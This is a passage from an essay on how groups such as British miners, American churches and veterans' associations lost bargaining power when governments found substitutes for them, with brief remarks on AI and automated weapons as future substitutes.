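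The reasons for that retreat are less clear. Vinen writes that stocks would not have lasted long. But a letter from the electricity board's side, in The Spectator's *Burning issue* (1987), said that power station stocks were exceptionally high and winter was nearly over. If the letter is right, ministers gave in to a strike they might have survived. They had seen what happened to Heath, and the stockpile could help them hold out only if they trusted it to last.

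Detailed planning began after the retreat. At first, ministers and officials wanted large coal stocks mainly to deter a strike. Each summer from 1981 to 1983, the electricity board took extra coal from the pits and paid for it only when burning it. The government covered the additional cost. It also treated railwaymen, steelworkers and electricians generously, to discourage them from supporting the miners as other unions had in 1972. A 1980 law reduced the benefits that strikers' families could claim.

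It is less certain how many coal-fired stations the government adapted to burn oil. The former BBC reporter Nicholas Jones writes in *Cabinet records reveal how news media was misled over power cut threat* that it converted stations in secret. But the official he quotes described conversion in March 1983 as a future prospect at "considerable cost", and Vinen finds that the energy secretary, Nigel Lawson, thought it would take too long. Most of the extra oil-fired power in 1984 probably came from oil-fired stations that the electricity board had built when oil was cheap and barely used after the price rises of the 1970s.

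### The strike of 1984–85

In March 1984 the coal board tried to close Cortonwood colliery in Yorkshire and announced plans to close about twenty pits. Miners in Yorkshire and Scotland walked out, and Arthur Scargill, president of the National Union of Mineworkers, spread the strike area by area without a national ballot.

Coal then generated over 80 per cent of Britain's electricity, according to *How the Miners' Strike Was Lost*, a History Today article by David Metz, an energy department official during the strike. The country was more dependent on coal than in 1972, when the miners had won. But coal's share in a normal year overstated the miners' strength, because the government could start up idle oil-fired power stations when it needed them.

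| | 1972 | 1973–74 | 1984–85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal's share of electricity | Roughly two-thirds | Roughly 60% | Over 80% |
| Stocks at power stations | Large, but short of oil to light the boilers | Shrinking after the overtime ban | 23 million tonnes in March 1984 |
| Main substitutes | Oil, which pickets blocked | Oil, scarce and expensive | Oil, nuclear power and coal from working pits |
| Length of strike | 7 weeks | 4 weeks, after a 3-month overtime ban | 51 weeks |
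| Result | Large pay rise | Large pay rise and a change of government | Return to work without an agreement |

A minister told Parliament that oil supplied 44 per cent of public electricity between April and December 1984 (Hansard, 1985). Jones, in *Elaborate subterfuge in power stations kept lights on during miners strike*, describes how the electricity board ran oil stations beyond their rated capacity and kept nuclear stations running after they were due for an overhaul.

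About 60 of the 170 pits were still working to some degree at the end of March, mostly in Nottinghamshire and the rest of the Midlands. Their deliveries to power stations rose from 300,000 tonnes a week in early April to 650,000 by September. Railway workers tried to stop this coal, and Callinicos, a Marxist writer who supported the strike, reports that they cut rail deliveries to the Trent Valley power stations from 400,000 tonnes a week to about 60,000. Lorries carried much of the rest, as Ridley's group had proposed.

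The outcome was still uncertain in July. Norman Tebbit, the trade and industry secretary, calculated that supplies would last only until mid-January 1985. The electricity board's chairman, Walter Marshall, was more confident, and told Thatcher that they would safely last until June and possibly until November. His estimate depended almost entirely on output from Nottinghamshire and the other working pits.

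The most serious threat to that output may have come from the pit deputies, who were responsible for safety underground. No pit could legally operate without them, so a strike by their small union could have closed the Nottinghamshire pits too. In the autumn they voted heavily to strike. The coal board then offered an independent review of proposed closures, and the deputies' leaders called off the strike, as Jones recounts in *Thatcher gets the measure of Scargill*. The review procedure later did little to save pits.

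Striking miners began returning in large numbers in November. The electricity board met record demand in January without power cuts. By February more than half of the union's members were at work, and on 3 March 1985 its delegates voted to go back without a settlement.

### Why the miners lost

Many people blame the defeat of the 1984–85 strike on the lack of a national ballot. In 1972, 58.8 per cent voted to strike, but almost all miners supported the strike once it began. In 1984, Nottinghamshire miners voted 73 per cent against striking in a local ballot, and most kept working. A national majority for the strike might have persuaded many of them to join, but it might have been impossible to win, since Scargill had already lost strike ballots in 1982 and 1983. His supporters argued that miners at profitable pits had no right to vote other miners out of a job.

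Miners found it harder to unite over closures than over pay, because a pay rise benefited everyone while closures threatened some coalfields much more than others. Officials had noticed this by 1979, when, according to New Statesman (2014), they preferred that any strike begin in spring and concern closures. Lawson had also helped a new coalfield in Leicestershire go ahead, partly to keep Midlands miners on good terms with the government. But Vinen finds no sign that anyone in government expected thousands of miners to work through a strike. Ministers had hoped only that the Midlands would vote against one.

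Policing kept the working pits open. According to ZNetwork's *Thatcher vs the miners*, ministers pressed the home secretary on 14 March to get chief constables to act more vigorously. The police then stopped large numbers of pickets from reaching Nottinghamshire. Vinen considers the policing more important than the stockpiles, since much of the coal the power stations burned was still underground when the strike began. But the police could only protect people who wanted to work. In 1972 they had kept Longannet, Scotland's largest power station, open against some 2,000 pickets, but the government still lost because hardly any miners were digging coal.

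The new union laws mattered much less. Ministers had little faith in them and feared that using them might bring other unions into the dispute. The courts did seize the NUM's funds in October 1984, but that followed a case in which working miners accused the union of breaking its own rules.

Metz thinks the season was crucial, because demand for electricity falls in spring. He argues that a united strike beginning in autumn would almost certainly have won. He may overestimate the importance of the season, since coal stocks are usually highest in autumn. The power stations held 34 million tonnes in October 1983, nearly 50% more than in March. Unity was probably more important than the season.

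British power stations normally burned about 80 million tonnes of coal a year, or 1.5 million a week. During the strike, their stocks fell from 23 million tonnes in March to 15.5 million at the end of August (Hansard, 1984), or by about 0.3 million a week. If the working pits delivered an average of 0.45 million tonnes a week, the stations were burning only about 0.75 million, half the normal amount. By this rough calculation, substitutes had to replace the other half.

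| Available to power stations | Burned per week (million tonnes) | Delivered per week (million tonnes) | Weeks until stocks run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks only | 1.5 | 0 | 15 |
| Stocks and working pits | 1.5 | 0.45 | 22 |
| Stocks and other fuels | 0.75 | 0 | 31 |
| Stocks, working pits and other fuels | 0.75 | 0.45 | 77 |

These figures overstate how long the government could have held out in one respect, because some of the saving came from low summer demand and stocks would have fallen faster in winter. The government would also have had to ration electricity well before the stocks ran out. Metz's own estimate for a complete strike is about six months, slightly less than the 31 weeks in the table.

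The strike lasted 51 weeks, too long for the government to have held out with only the other fuels or only the working pits. Each made the other more effective, so it makes little sense to ask what fraction of the defeat each one caused. In the formula for the cost of a refusal, oil raised the share of the miners' contribution that the government could replace, and the split in the union reduced the share of members who refused. The government probably needed substitutes to win, but a united union could have won despite the substitutes available in 1984.

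The government needed to maintain the electricity supply for longer than the strikers could live without wages, but it didn't have to show that it could do without miners permanently. It could also afford a substitute that made no commercial sense. Oil was much more expensive than coal, and the strike cost the government more than £2 billion, but ministers were willing to pay that once. Similarly, an AI system too unreliable or expensive to replace a workforce permanently might still be adequate for the length of a strike.

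### After the strike

The government continued to treat the miners as a threat for some time. The Cabinet Office's *Power Station Endurance* briefing covered the stocks needed to withstand industrial action in the winter of 1986–87 and the recovery of the extra cost through higher electricity prices.

The danger faded as the industry shrank. Before the strike, Britain had around 180 deep mines and 180,000 miners, according to the Morning Star, a left-wing newspaper. After the government privatised electricity in 1990, power companies built gas-fired stations, and gas's share of the country's electricity rose from almost nothing to about 40 per cent in ten years. The last deep coal mine, Kellingley in Yorkshire, closed in 2015, and the last coal-fired power station, in Nottinghamshire, closed in 2024. Metz thinks a victory in 1985 would have delayed this decline but not prevented it, because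 old pits become more expensive to work and coal is polluting. The miners might still have won a slower decline, giving their towns more time to find other work.

Pit closures also affected the miners who had kept working during the strike. Many in Nottinghamshire left the NUM in 1985 and formed a separate union, the Union of Democratic Mineworkers. The government had depended on them for a year, but they had asked for few lasting commitments in return. In 1992 it announced the closure of 31 of the remaining 50 pits, including several of theirs, and the new union's president protested by staying underground at one of them for a week. The NUM, which had once helped to bring down a prime minister, eventually had fewer than a thousand members.

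Miners' welfare clubs also depended on the pits. From the 1920s, a levy on coal paid for many of their halls and sports grounds, and miners supported them through small deductions from their wages. When a pit closed, its club lost that income and many of its regulars. Some clubs shut, while others survived as community centres with the help of volunteers and grants. Grimethorpe's colliery band still performs, although its pit closed in 1993, and the Durham Miners' Gala still draws large crowds, although the county has no working mines. These associations have lasted well, but they have no bargaining power.

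The miners' political influence declined more slowly than their industrial power. The NUM had sponsored Labour MPs, including Dennis Skinner, who represented the Derbyshire mining seat of Bolsover from 1970 until 2019, when he lost it to a Conservative and Labour lost several other former mining seats. Brexit was a major factor in those results, but the pits and union branches that had tied these towns to Labour had also gone. Labour won Bolsover back in 2024.

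Former miners have continued to win concessions through the courts and at elections. Metz records about 600,000 compensation claims for lung disease and injuries from vibrating machinery, worth £7 billion. By 2024 former miners could no longer threaten to stop a power station, but the new Labour government still transferred £1.5 billion from a reserve fund to the mineworkers' pension scheme that year. This raised the pensions of about 112,000 people by roughly a third.

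## American churches and the growth of public relief

The miners lost much of their bargaining power once power stations could burn other fuels. American churches went through a similar change in the 1930s, when the federal government began to help the poor on a scale that no church could match. If churches had influence because they supplied this help, some of that influence should have disappeared then.

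Economists have mostly studied crowding out, in which a private or church service shrinks when the state provides the same service. Crowding out is easier to measure than a loss of influence, but either can happen without the other. For example, a church could close its soup kitchens and keep its access to the governor.

### Church relief before the New Deal

By the early twentieth century, churches helped poor families directly, found people jobs, visited hospital patients and taught hygiene. They expanded this work in the decades before the Depression, according to *Religion and the Great Depression*. *Faith-Based Charity and Crowd Out During the Great Depression* (Gruber and Hungerman, 2005) reports that congregations spent over $150 million in 1926 on things other than running and maintaining their churches. That year, state governments spent $23 million on charity and local governments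 spent $37 million, while federal relief was negligible.

The comparison makes the churches' contribution look larger than it was, because their $150 million included foreign missions and payments to denominational headquarters. The local government figure also seems to cover only cities of more than 30,000 people. Private help of all kinds was patchy. *The real Depression* (Greene, 2016) describes a great-grandfather, a miner, who sent two of his sisters to an orphanage soon after the First World War because he couldn't afford to keep them. The orphanage refused a third sister because she was chronically ill.

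### How much the New Deal displaced

Public aid grew more than sixfold between 1933 and 1939, under President Roosevelt's New Deal, while church charity fell. The New Deal may not have caused the fall, since people who had lost their jobs had less to give to their churches.

Gruber and Hungerman used the yearbooks of six large Protestant denominations, which had over a fifth of the country's churches, to work out their charitable spending in each state from 1929 to 1939. Spending per member stayed fairly flat through the worst years of the Depression, then dropped sharply in 1933, when the New Deal began. It averaged $3.27 a year before then and $2.30 afterwards, in 1929 dollars. The timing suggests that the Depression wasn't the main cause of the drop.

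They then estimated an equation of this form:

Church charity per member = a + b × public relief per head + controls + fixed effects

If relief crowds out charity, b is negative. The controls include income and employment in each state. The fixed effects include one for each denomination in each state and one for each region in each year.

Even so, a state might have received more relief because its economy was in worse shape than the controls could capture. Gruber and Hungerman therefore needed a factor that changed relief spending but was unrelated to local hardship, and they used how long a state's congressmen had served on the House Appropriations Committee. James Buchanan of Texas, who chaired the committee, died of a heart attack in 1937. Relief spending in Texas fell by 15 per cent the following year, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent in other states. His death had no obvious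 effect on church giving to the poor except through relief spending.

Using only the differences in relief that came from committee service, they found that each extra dollar of relief per head reduced church charity by 5.7 cents per member. Relief averaged $16.44 per head from 1933 onwards, so the predicted fall is

$16.44 × 0.057 ≈ $0.94 per member

The actual fall was $0.97, so the New Deal can account for nearly all of it. About half of Americans were church members, which means a dollar of relief displaced roughly 3 cents of church charity across the population.

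A second method compared states that could easily borrow to match federal grants with states whose constitutions made borrowing hard. It gave a larger estimate of about 6 cents, but this falls close to zero when one of the Presbyterian denominations is excluded. The yearbooks also leave out Catholics, who ran many of the country's orphanages and hospitals, so the evidence is stronger for Protestant churches than for churches in general.

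Churches therefore cut their charity by about 30 per cent, which was only 3 per cent of what the government spent. The size of the government's spending matters much more for bargaining power than the cut does. The table compares church charity with public relief, using Gruber and Hungerman's totals. The shares are rough because the categories don't match exactly.

| | Church charity per year | Public relief per year | Churches' share |
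|---|---|---|---|
| 1926 | $150 million | $60 million | 71% |
| 1933–39 | About $126 million | $2 billion | 6% |
| 1933–39, if churches had cut nothing | $180 million | $2 billion | 8% |

Even if churches had kept giving as much as before, their share of all relief would have collapsed as public spending grew. Similarly, a charity whose volunteers work as hard as ever could become unimportant to a government if AI systems did twenty times as much of the same work.

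Few churches seem to have regarded this as a defeat. According to the magazine Arc, clergy of many political and theological views supported the New Deal, partly because they knew the Depression had weakened their own ability to help. Their spending had held up until 1933, but the number of people who needed it had grown. One Mississippi Methodist was delighted that the government was finally trying things the church had demanded for 25 years, and saw public relief as a concession the churches had won.

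### When the government cut back

If public relief displaces church charity, cutting relief should bring some of that charity back. Hungerman (2005) tested this in *Are church and state substitutes?* using the 1996 welfare reform, which took many benefits away from non-citizen immigrants. Among poor households headed by a non-citizen, the share receiving food stamps fell from 26.3 per cent in 1994 to 19.1 per cent in 1997, a much larger fall than among comparable citizen households.

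Counties with many non-citizens therefore lost more welfare money than others. Hungerman compared about 11,000 congregations of the Presbyterian Church (USA) from 1994 to 2000 and found that each dollar per head that a county lost in welfare led its congregations to spend about 40 cents more per member on local projects. By his estimates, a county where a tenth of the people were non-citizens lost about $31 per head more than a county with none. Its Presbyterian congregations would have spent about $12 more per member, against an average of $57.

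If all churches responded as the Presbyterians did, they replaced between 20 and 38 cents of each dollar the government cut. That is a big assumption, because Presbyterians are richer than most American churchgoers. The response was far larger than in the 1930s, when churches cut 3 cents for each dollar of new relief, although they had less than 10 cents to cut.

Congregations did more when the government did less, but they didn't ask for anything in return. This points to a difference between churches and unions, which the formula for the cost of a refusal captures in p, the share of members who would join one. A church that believes it has a duty to feed people will find it very hard to stop in order to pressure a mayor, so p is low even where the need is great.

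In 2009, the Catholic Archdiocese of Washington warned that it might have to end the social services it ran for the city, including homeless shelters, if the council legalised same-sex marriage without broader religious exemptions. The council passed the law by 11 votes to 2. The archdiocese's charity kept the shelters open, but it gave up its foster-care programme, which another organisation took over, and stopped offering health insurance to the spouses of new employees.

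### Welfare and religion across countries

Churches might also lose influence indirectly, if people who once relied on them for help stop coming. Gill and Lundsgaarde (2004), in *State Welfare Spending and Religiosity*, argue that this explains much of the difference in religiosity between countries. Some people go to church partly for practical help, and they have less reason to go when the state offers the same help. According to Khan's summary of the results in *God & welfare*, countries that spend a larger share of GDP on welfare have lower church attendance and more people with no religion, even after adjusting for income, urbanisation and the regulation of religion.

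Storm (2017), in *Welfare spending reduces religious participation*, likewise finds that people are more religious on average in countries with low incomes and little social spending. But comparisons between countries can't easily separate cause from effect. For example, religious voters may oppose welfare because it competes with their churches. *The Political Economy of Beliefs* argues that the separation of church and state helps explain both high religiosity and low welfare spending, in which case neither has to cause the other.

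Evidence from within the United States fits the theory badly, especially over the longer term. Hungerman found no clear effect of the 1996 welfare cuts on donations or on the share of members who attended services. But the study covered only four years, which may be too short for people to change their habits, and few of the Presbyterians it covered were on welfare.

### The membership record

Gallup first asked Americans in 1937 whether they belonged to a house of worship, and 73 per cent said they did. The figure was still 70 per cent in 1999, by which time the government had introduced Social Security, food stamps, Medicare and Medicaid. Membership then fell to 45 per cent by 2023. The steep decline began a few years after a welfare cut, which is the opposite of what Gill and Lundsgaarde's theory predicts, although spending on health care and pensions kept growing.

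Other surveys find lower membership. In Pew Research Center's *Religious attendance and congregational involvement* (2025), which used a 2023–24 survey, 37 per cent of adults belonged to a congregation and 33 per cent attended in person at least monthly. Pew's previous survey, in 2014, put monthly attendance at 50 per cent, but interviewers asked the question by telephone. People tend to claim more churchgoing to an interviewer than on a form, so some of the apparent drop isn't real. This may also partly explain why Gallup's membership figure is higher than Pew's.

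Formal membership matters less to some churches than it used to, and one in ten non-members still attend every Sunday (Christianity Today, *1 in 10 Non-Church Members Still Show Up Every Sunday*, 2021). But a list of members who have made some commitment probably gives a church more bargaining power than high attendance does.

AI can't have caused most of this decline. Membership had been below half for about two years when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and religion in America has been fairly stable since. Pew found that 70 per cent of adults identified with a religion in 2026, compared with 71 per cent in 2020, according to Christianity Daily's *7 in 10 Americans Identify With a Religion* (2026). Talk of a revival also seems premature. PRRI (2026), a research organisation, surveyed 40,000 adults during 2025 and saw no sign of people returning to church. Cooperman (2026), in *Religion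 Remains Stable in the U.S., With Mixed Signals for Young Adults*, found no clear evidence that any generation had become more religious. Gallup's *Americans' Religious Engagement Holds at Lower Levels* reports that 57 per cent of adults seldom or never attended services in 2025.

The long decline is mainly generational. In Pew Research Center's *Decline of Christianity in the U.S. Has Slowed, May Have Leveled Off* (2025), 80 per cent of the oldest adults were Christians, but only 46 per cent of those aged 18 to 24. The recent stability can't last unless young people become more religious as they age.

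Young people are less religious partly because fewer of them grew up in religious homes. Sexual abuse scandals also drove some Catholics away. Americans were leaving clubs and lodges as well, so the cause may not be specific to religion. Politics also seems important. Between 2007 and 2023–24 the Christian share of self-described liberals fell from 62 to 37 per cent, but the share of conservatives fell much less. A general cause such as welfare or television is unlikely to have affected liberals so much more than conservatives.

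### Moral authority and access

The political scientist Anna Grzymala-Busse gives services little role in explaining church influence. In *Nations under God* (2015), she compares Ireland with Italy, Poland with Croatia, and the United States with Canada. She argues that the most influential churches have moral authority, meaning that people see them as defending the whole nation rather than a party or their own interests. Where a church has defended the nation against foreign rule or dictatorship, national and religious identity can become almost the same.

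Politicians who need such a church's blessing may give it what Grzymala-Busse calls institutional access. The church's representatives help write laws, sit on joint committees with ministers and have a say in appointments. This works best out of public view, because even in very religious countries most people dislike churches meddling in politics. A church that openly allies with a party can also win concessions, but it loses moral authority with the other side's voters.

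American churches have mostly had to rely on party alliances. The figures for liberals and conservatives largely fit what Grzymala-Busse would expect, although it's unclear from them whether the alliance or the departures came first.

Recent American polls also show how easily attention can be mistaken for influence. In Gallup's *Values and Beliefs* (2026), 39 per cent of adults said that religion was gaining influence on American life, up from 20 per cent two years earlier. Pew Research Center (2025) found a similar jump between early 2024 and early 2025. Church membership did not surge in those years, but Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Gallup points out that two of the lowest readings came just after Democrats won control of the federal government. People's answers may depend as much on who is in office as on what churches achieve.

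Under Trump, many federal departments have held prayer services or Bible studies, and a task force is looking for anti-Christian bias, Religion News Service reports. A government gives up almost nothing by holding a prayer service. The Supreme Court's 2022 decision to end the constitutional right to abortion was a real concession, which Catholic bishops and many evangelical leaders had sought for decades. Trump had promised to appoint judges who would end that right, and about four fifths of white evangelical voters supported him in 2016. Those churches had lost members, and the government had long since replaced most of their poor relief, but a Republican candidate still couldn't win without their voters.

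### Poland

Poland is a good place to compare the two accounts because its government took over the church's social services much more thoroughly than the New Deal did. By 1950 the communist state had seized church hospitals, most church land and Caritas, the church's main charity. It later provided most people with health care, schooling and a pension. If the church had depended on these services for its influence, it should have had little by the 1970s.

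The Catholic Church was stronger in Poland than almost anywhere else in Europe. Millions of people came to see John Paul II, the Polish pope, when he visited in 1979. During the shipyard strikes of August 1980, the government was so anxious for calm that state television broadcast a sermon by Cardinal Wyszyński, the head of the Polish church, appealing for restraint. The strikers had demanded access to the media for churches, and state radio began to broadcast Sunday Mass in September.

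The Polish church won much more after communism fell. In 1990 the education ministry brought religious lessons back into state schools without a vote in parliament. In 1993 parliament banned most abortions, after ignoring a petition for a referendum with more than a million signatures. Poland kept a large welfare state throughout, and now spends over a fifth of its GDP on social programmes.

This is strong evidence that a church can have influence without running hospitals or feeding the poor. But it doesn't show that a church can keep its influence when the state doesn't need it for anything. Poland's communists needed someone the strikers trusted, and the governments of the 1990s needed the public to be patient during painful economic reforms. In 2003 a left-wing government that had promised to relax the abortion law wanted the church's support in the referendum on joining the European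 Union. The bishops supported membership, and the government did not change the law. Polish feminists accused the two sides of making a deal. In each case the church supplied public consent, and the state had no good substitute for it.

Grzymala-Busse's account also helps to explain the Polish church's later loss of influence. The church grew close to the Law and Justice party, which governed from 2015 to 2023. In 2020 the Constitutional Tribunal, which the party had packed with its own judges, banned abortion in nearly all remaining cases. Hundreds of thousands of people protested, some inside churches during Mass. By the church's count, Sunday attendance among Catholics fell from 37 per cent in 2019 to about 29 per cent in 2023, although the pandemic was partly responsible. In 2025 a new government halved religious lessons in state schools to one hour a week, over the bishops' objections.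 The church had become less valuable as an ally because fewer people followed it, not because the state had found a new substitute for anything it supplied.

### Chatbots as advisers and companions

AI could weaken churches' moral authority if people begin to take their troubles to a chatbot instead of a priest or a friend from church. Many people already ask chatbots for personal advice, and some treat them as companions. How much churches lose depends on how many of these people would otherwise have gone to the clergy. Probably very few would have in countries where most young people had already stopped going to church.

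A chatbot may replace a pastor's advice more easily than it can replace a congregation. People who meet at church every week get to know each other, and can organise a protest or drive each other to the polls. Someone who gets excellent advice from a chatbot has no such group to call on. If many people came to church only for advice and then stopped coming, the church would be less able to mobilise people, even if its teaching were still as respected.

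### The Vatican on AI and work

The Catholic Church has tried to influence how people use AI through its moral authority. In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et nova*, a long note on artificial and human intelligence. It says AI should assist human judgement rather than replace it, and that no machine can offer a real human relationship. It warns that AI can strip workers of their skills, subject them to automated surveillance and force them to keep pace with machines. It also warns that replacing workers could enrich a few people while making many poorer.

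Two days after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because of Leo XIII, whose encyclical *Rerum novarum* (1891) addressed the treatment of workers in the industrial revolution. He said that AI now posed new challenges to "human dignity, justice and labour". For the church's World Communications Day in 2026, he chose the theme of preserving human voices and faces.

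These statements have attracted much attention, but it is much harder to find a concession that an AI company or government made because of them. The closest example is the earlier Rome Call for AI Ethics, which Microsoft and IBM signed with the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life in 2020. Its signatories endorsed principles such as transparency, inclusion and reliability, but Microsoft had already published a very similar list in 2018, and the Rome Call has no means of enforcement. Better evidence of the church's influence would be a company that gave up a profitable product, or kept workers it could have replaced, because the church asked it to.

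*Rerum novarum* didn't force employers to do anything either, but it declared that workers had a right to a living wage and to form associations. Catholics in Belgium, Italy and elsewhere then built unions and parties that could strike and win elections. Many of those organisations have since closed or dropped their religious identity. Italy's Christian Democrats, who had led nearly every government since the war, dissolved in 1994. Belgium's Christian union confederation still has well over a million members, so employers may have to negotiate with it even if they ignore the pope's views on AI.

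## American membership associations from the mass army to paid staff

Soon after the Second World War the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, had about three million members, and Washington reporters commonly regarded it as the most powerful pressure group. Its influence came from wars fought by millions of drafted men and from the local branches those men ran. The United States replaced drafted soldiers with professionals in 1973. In the same period many American associations came to rely on paid staff and donors instead of active members.

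### Why a mass army might bring votes

Tilly argued that rulers granted rights because they needed soldiers. Ticchi and Vindigni (2008) turn this into an economic model in *War and Endogenous Democracy*. A rich elite needs conscripts to fight hard, but officers can't fully monitor each man's effort, so the soldiers need their own reason to want victory. The elite can promise them money, but the soldiers know it will have little reason to keep paying once peace looks secure. The vote is a more believable offer because voters can tax the rich themselves and the elite can't easily take the vote back.

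A simplified version with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose the elite keeps its promise only while

T < q × L

where T is the yearly cost of the payments, q is the chance of another war that year, and L is what the elite would lose if the soldiers then refused to fight. Let T be $2 billion and L be $20 billion. Just after a war, when q is 0.2, breaking the promise risks $4 billion, so the elite pays. After a long peace, q might be 0.02. Breaking the promise then risks only $0.4 billion, and the payments stop.

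Ticchi and Vindigni conclude that an elite is most likely to concede the vote when the foreign threat is moderate. When the threat is grave, L is so large that soldiers will believe a promise of money, and when it is slight, the elite offers nothing. They restrict the argument to conscripted mass armies, since a ruler can pay professionals a wage instead.

Mass armies depended on technology. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) presents data on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before railways, an army of a million men would soon have starved, because armies mostly fed themselves from the land they marched through. After 1859, when France first made heavy use of railways in a war, the great powers' wartime armies were on average about 2 million men larger. To fill them, governments had to draft middle-class men, who had often been able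 to buy their way out. After 1970, when guided missiles could destroy targets from far away, wartime armies were about 1.2 million men smaller. The evidence on missiles is weaker than the evidence on railways, because great powers have fought few wars since 1970 and nuclear weapons may also have made large armies less useful.

These figures explain the size of armies but don't show whether large armies brought rights. Onorato and colleagues also found that democracies mobilised about 1.3 percentage points more of their population than other great powers at war, after allowing for railways, wealth and other differences. Some of the influence may therefore run from rights to army size, perhaps because governments that had already granted rights found it easier to raise soldiers.

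In *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (2018), Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues tested the link to voting directly. They examined 1,371 cases, each a single country in a single year when some men still couldn't vote. In 47 of them, the government extended the vote to men from more social classes. The table gives their estimates of how likely such an extension was in any one year.

| | Peace | War |
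|---|---|---|
| No conscription | About 1.5% | About 1.5% |
| Conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

At these rates, a country that fought a four-year war with conscripts would have about a 40 per cent chance of extending the vote, compared with 9 per cent over four years of peace. Conscription had no effect on reforms that gave the vote only to women. This fits the theory, since hardly any governments conscripted women.

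But 47 extensions is a small sample to divide among four situations. Ingesson and colleagues also found no link between conscription and fuller democracy, such as a government that answers to an elected parliament. Germany gave men over 25 the vote in 1871, just after its war with France, but the parliament they elected could not dismiss the chancellor.

The United States isn't in the study because, on paper, all its men could already vote. In practice, most Black men in the South could not vote until 1965, although they had fought in both world wars. The voting age is a better American example for the theory. During the Vietnam War, campaigners argued that men who could be drafted at 18 were old enough to vote, and in 1971 a constitutional amendment lowered the voting age from 21 to 18. The draft ended two years later, but 18-year-olds kept the vote.

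### The American Legion and the GI Bill

Veterans of the First World War founded the American Legion in 1919. It soon had more than 10,000 local posts, but it often lost its arguments with presidents. In 1932 about 20,000 veterans came to Washington to demand early payment of a bonus that Congress had promised for 1945, and the army drove out the last of them with tear gas and burned their shacks. In 1933 Roosevelt told the Legion that having worn a uniform did not entitle a man to special benefits. Congress paid the bonus in 1936 over his veto.

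By 1943, with millions of Americans in uniform, Roosevelt had changed his mind about special benefits for veterans. He asked Congress to help them with education and training, but the American Legion wanted more, and Harry Colmery, a former Legion commander, drafted its bill. The political scientist Theda Skocpol compares the two plans in a 1996 essay for The American Prospect, and the National Endowment for the Humanities' *How the GI Bill Became Law in Spite of Some Veterans Groups* gives the final terms.

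| | Roosevelt, 1943 | The Legion, January 1944 | The law, June 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | One year, and more for a selected minority | Up to four years for nearly all veterans | Up to four years, with up to $500 a year for tuition and $50 to $75 a month to live on |
| Unemployment | Insurance | A year of benefits | $20 a week for up to 52 weeks |
| Loans | None | For homes, farms and businesses | Up to $2,000 at 4 per cent |

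The Legion kept a chart of where every member of Congress stood. If one wavered, posts in his district sent him telegrams and letters. A national petition gathered more than a million signatures. Four other veterans' organisations opposed the bill because they thought disabled veterans should come first.

The GI Bill nearly failed at the last stage. John Rankin, a segregationist from Mississippi who chaired the House veterans' committee, objected to giving Black veterans the same benefits as white ones. When negotiators from the House and Senate were one vote short of agreement, Rankin refused to count the proxy of an absent colleague, John Gibson. The American Legion enlisted telephone operators and radio stations to find Gibson, who was ill at home in Georgia. They reached him at about eleven at night, an army car drove him 150 miles to a flight, and he cast the deciding vote the next morning.

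About 7.8 million veterans, just over half of those who returned, used the education benefits, and the loans helped 4.3 million buy homes within a decade. Black veterans got much less, because local officials, colleges and banks could turn them away. The historian Ira Katznelson reports that in 1947 Black veterans received two of more than 3,000 government-guaranteed loans in a group of Mississippi cities.

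The theory of the mass army explains only part of this victory. The government badly needed its soldiers in June 1944, but they could hardly refuse to fight until Congress passed a bill. Politicians had more to fear from what the soldiers might do after the war, when they could vote against them or, if unemployed, camp in Washington as veterans had before. The Legion had its own reason to be generous to the new veterans. It had opened membership to them in 1942 and needed them to replace its ageing members, and about two million joined.

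The American Legion's strength also outlasted the war. In 1949 a commission under former president Herbert Hoover proposed moving veterans' hospitals into a general medical agency and weakening veterans' preference for government jobs. Politicians from both parties, the main newspapers and business groups supported the plan. *Veterans as a Social Movement* (Burtin 2020) describes how the Legion sent its state branches ready-made editorials and speeches, and urged members to press their own representatives. Congress and the president adopted more than 70 per cent of the commission's recommendations, but none of the major ones on veterans.

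Burtin concludes that veterans kept their benefits by organising, and that public gratitude would not have been enough. In a 1950 poll, only 44 per cent of Americans sided with the veterans' groups on the proposed break-up of the veterans' agency, while 34 per cent sided with the commission. The Legion's 15,000 posts gave it members in nearly every congressional district. Many members were small businessmen, civil servants and professionals, and nearly all were white, so three million farm labourers might not have had the same effect.

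### After the draft

The American Legion's influence in Washington began to decline in the 1950s, according to *Forging a Veteran-State Social Contract*, a dissertation on the organisation. Later veterans, including men drafted for Korea and Vietnam, received smaller benefits for facing the same dangers. The end of the draft can't have started the decline, because the government drafted men until 1973.

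Some veterans' benefits grew a great deal after conscription ended in 1973, although benefits should have fallen further if governments reward soldiers mainly because they conscript them. A new GI Bill in 2008 paid full tuition at public universities and a housing allowance. The American Legion attributes the bill's quick passage to young veterans who gathered at the Capitol that April. In 2022 Congress expanded health care and disability payments for veterans exposed to toxic smoke and chemicals, at a cost of roughly $280 billion over ten years. Veterans also kept their advantage in government hiring. Burtin notes that they held almost a third of federal jobs in the 2010s, although they were about 6 per cent of the population.

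A professional army still has to persuade people to join. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the 2008 bill would raise recruitment by 16 per cent and cut re-enlistment by about as much, because soldiers would leave to go to college. The Pentagon had resisted the bill for that reason, and Congress responded by letting soldiers who stayed longer pass the benefit to their families. Potential recruits have the bargaining power of scarce workers, since they can take another job. The rest of the population has lost some of its bargaining power. During the war in Afghanistan, only about half of one per cent of Americans were on active duty at any time, so most families had no relative at risk.

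Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that autonomous weapons would go further. It shares Tilly's view that citizenship came from mass armies, and adds that a government avoids much of the public debate and grief of war when it sends machines instead of people. A government with a fully automated army would have no soldiers to reward. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a dictator could use such an army against uprisings.

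Ukraine best shows how far machines have replaced soldiers. Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line*, describes how three flying drones and two ground robots killed five Russian soldiers who had slipped behind Ukrainian lines, with no Ukrainian troops nearby. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, explains that machines increasingly hold the front because Ukraine has too few soldiers. But people remotely operated the machines in the attack Noone describes, and Ukraine still drafts men. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) argues that trying to fight without people on the ground can lead to a loss of control that only large numbers of foot soldiers can reverse.

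Machines are still a long way from replacing armies, but they may weaken soldiers' claims before then, because conscription was linked to voting rights only in wartime, when conscripts were risking their lives. If robots take over the most dangerous work, a government could keep a large conscript army and still feel it owed its soldiers less.

### From chapters to mailing lists

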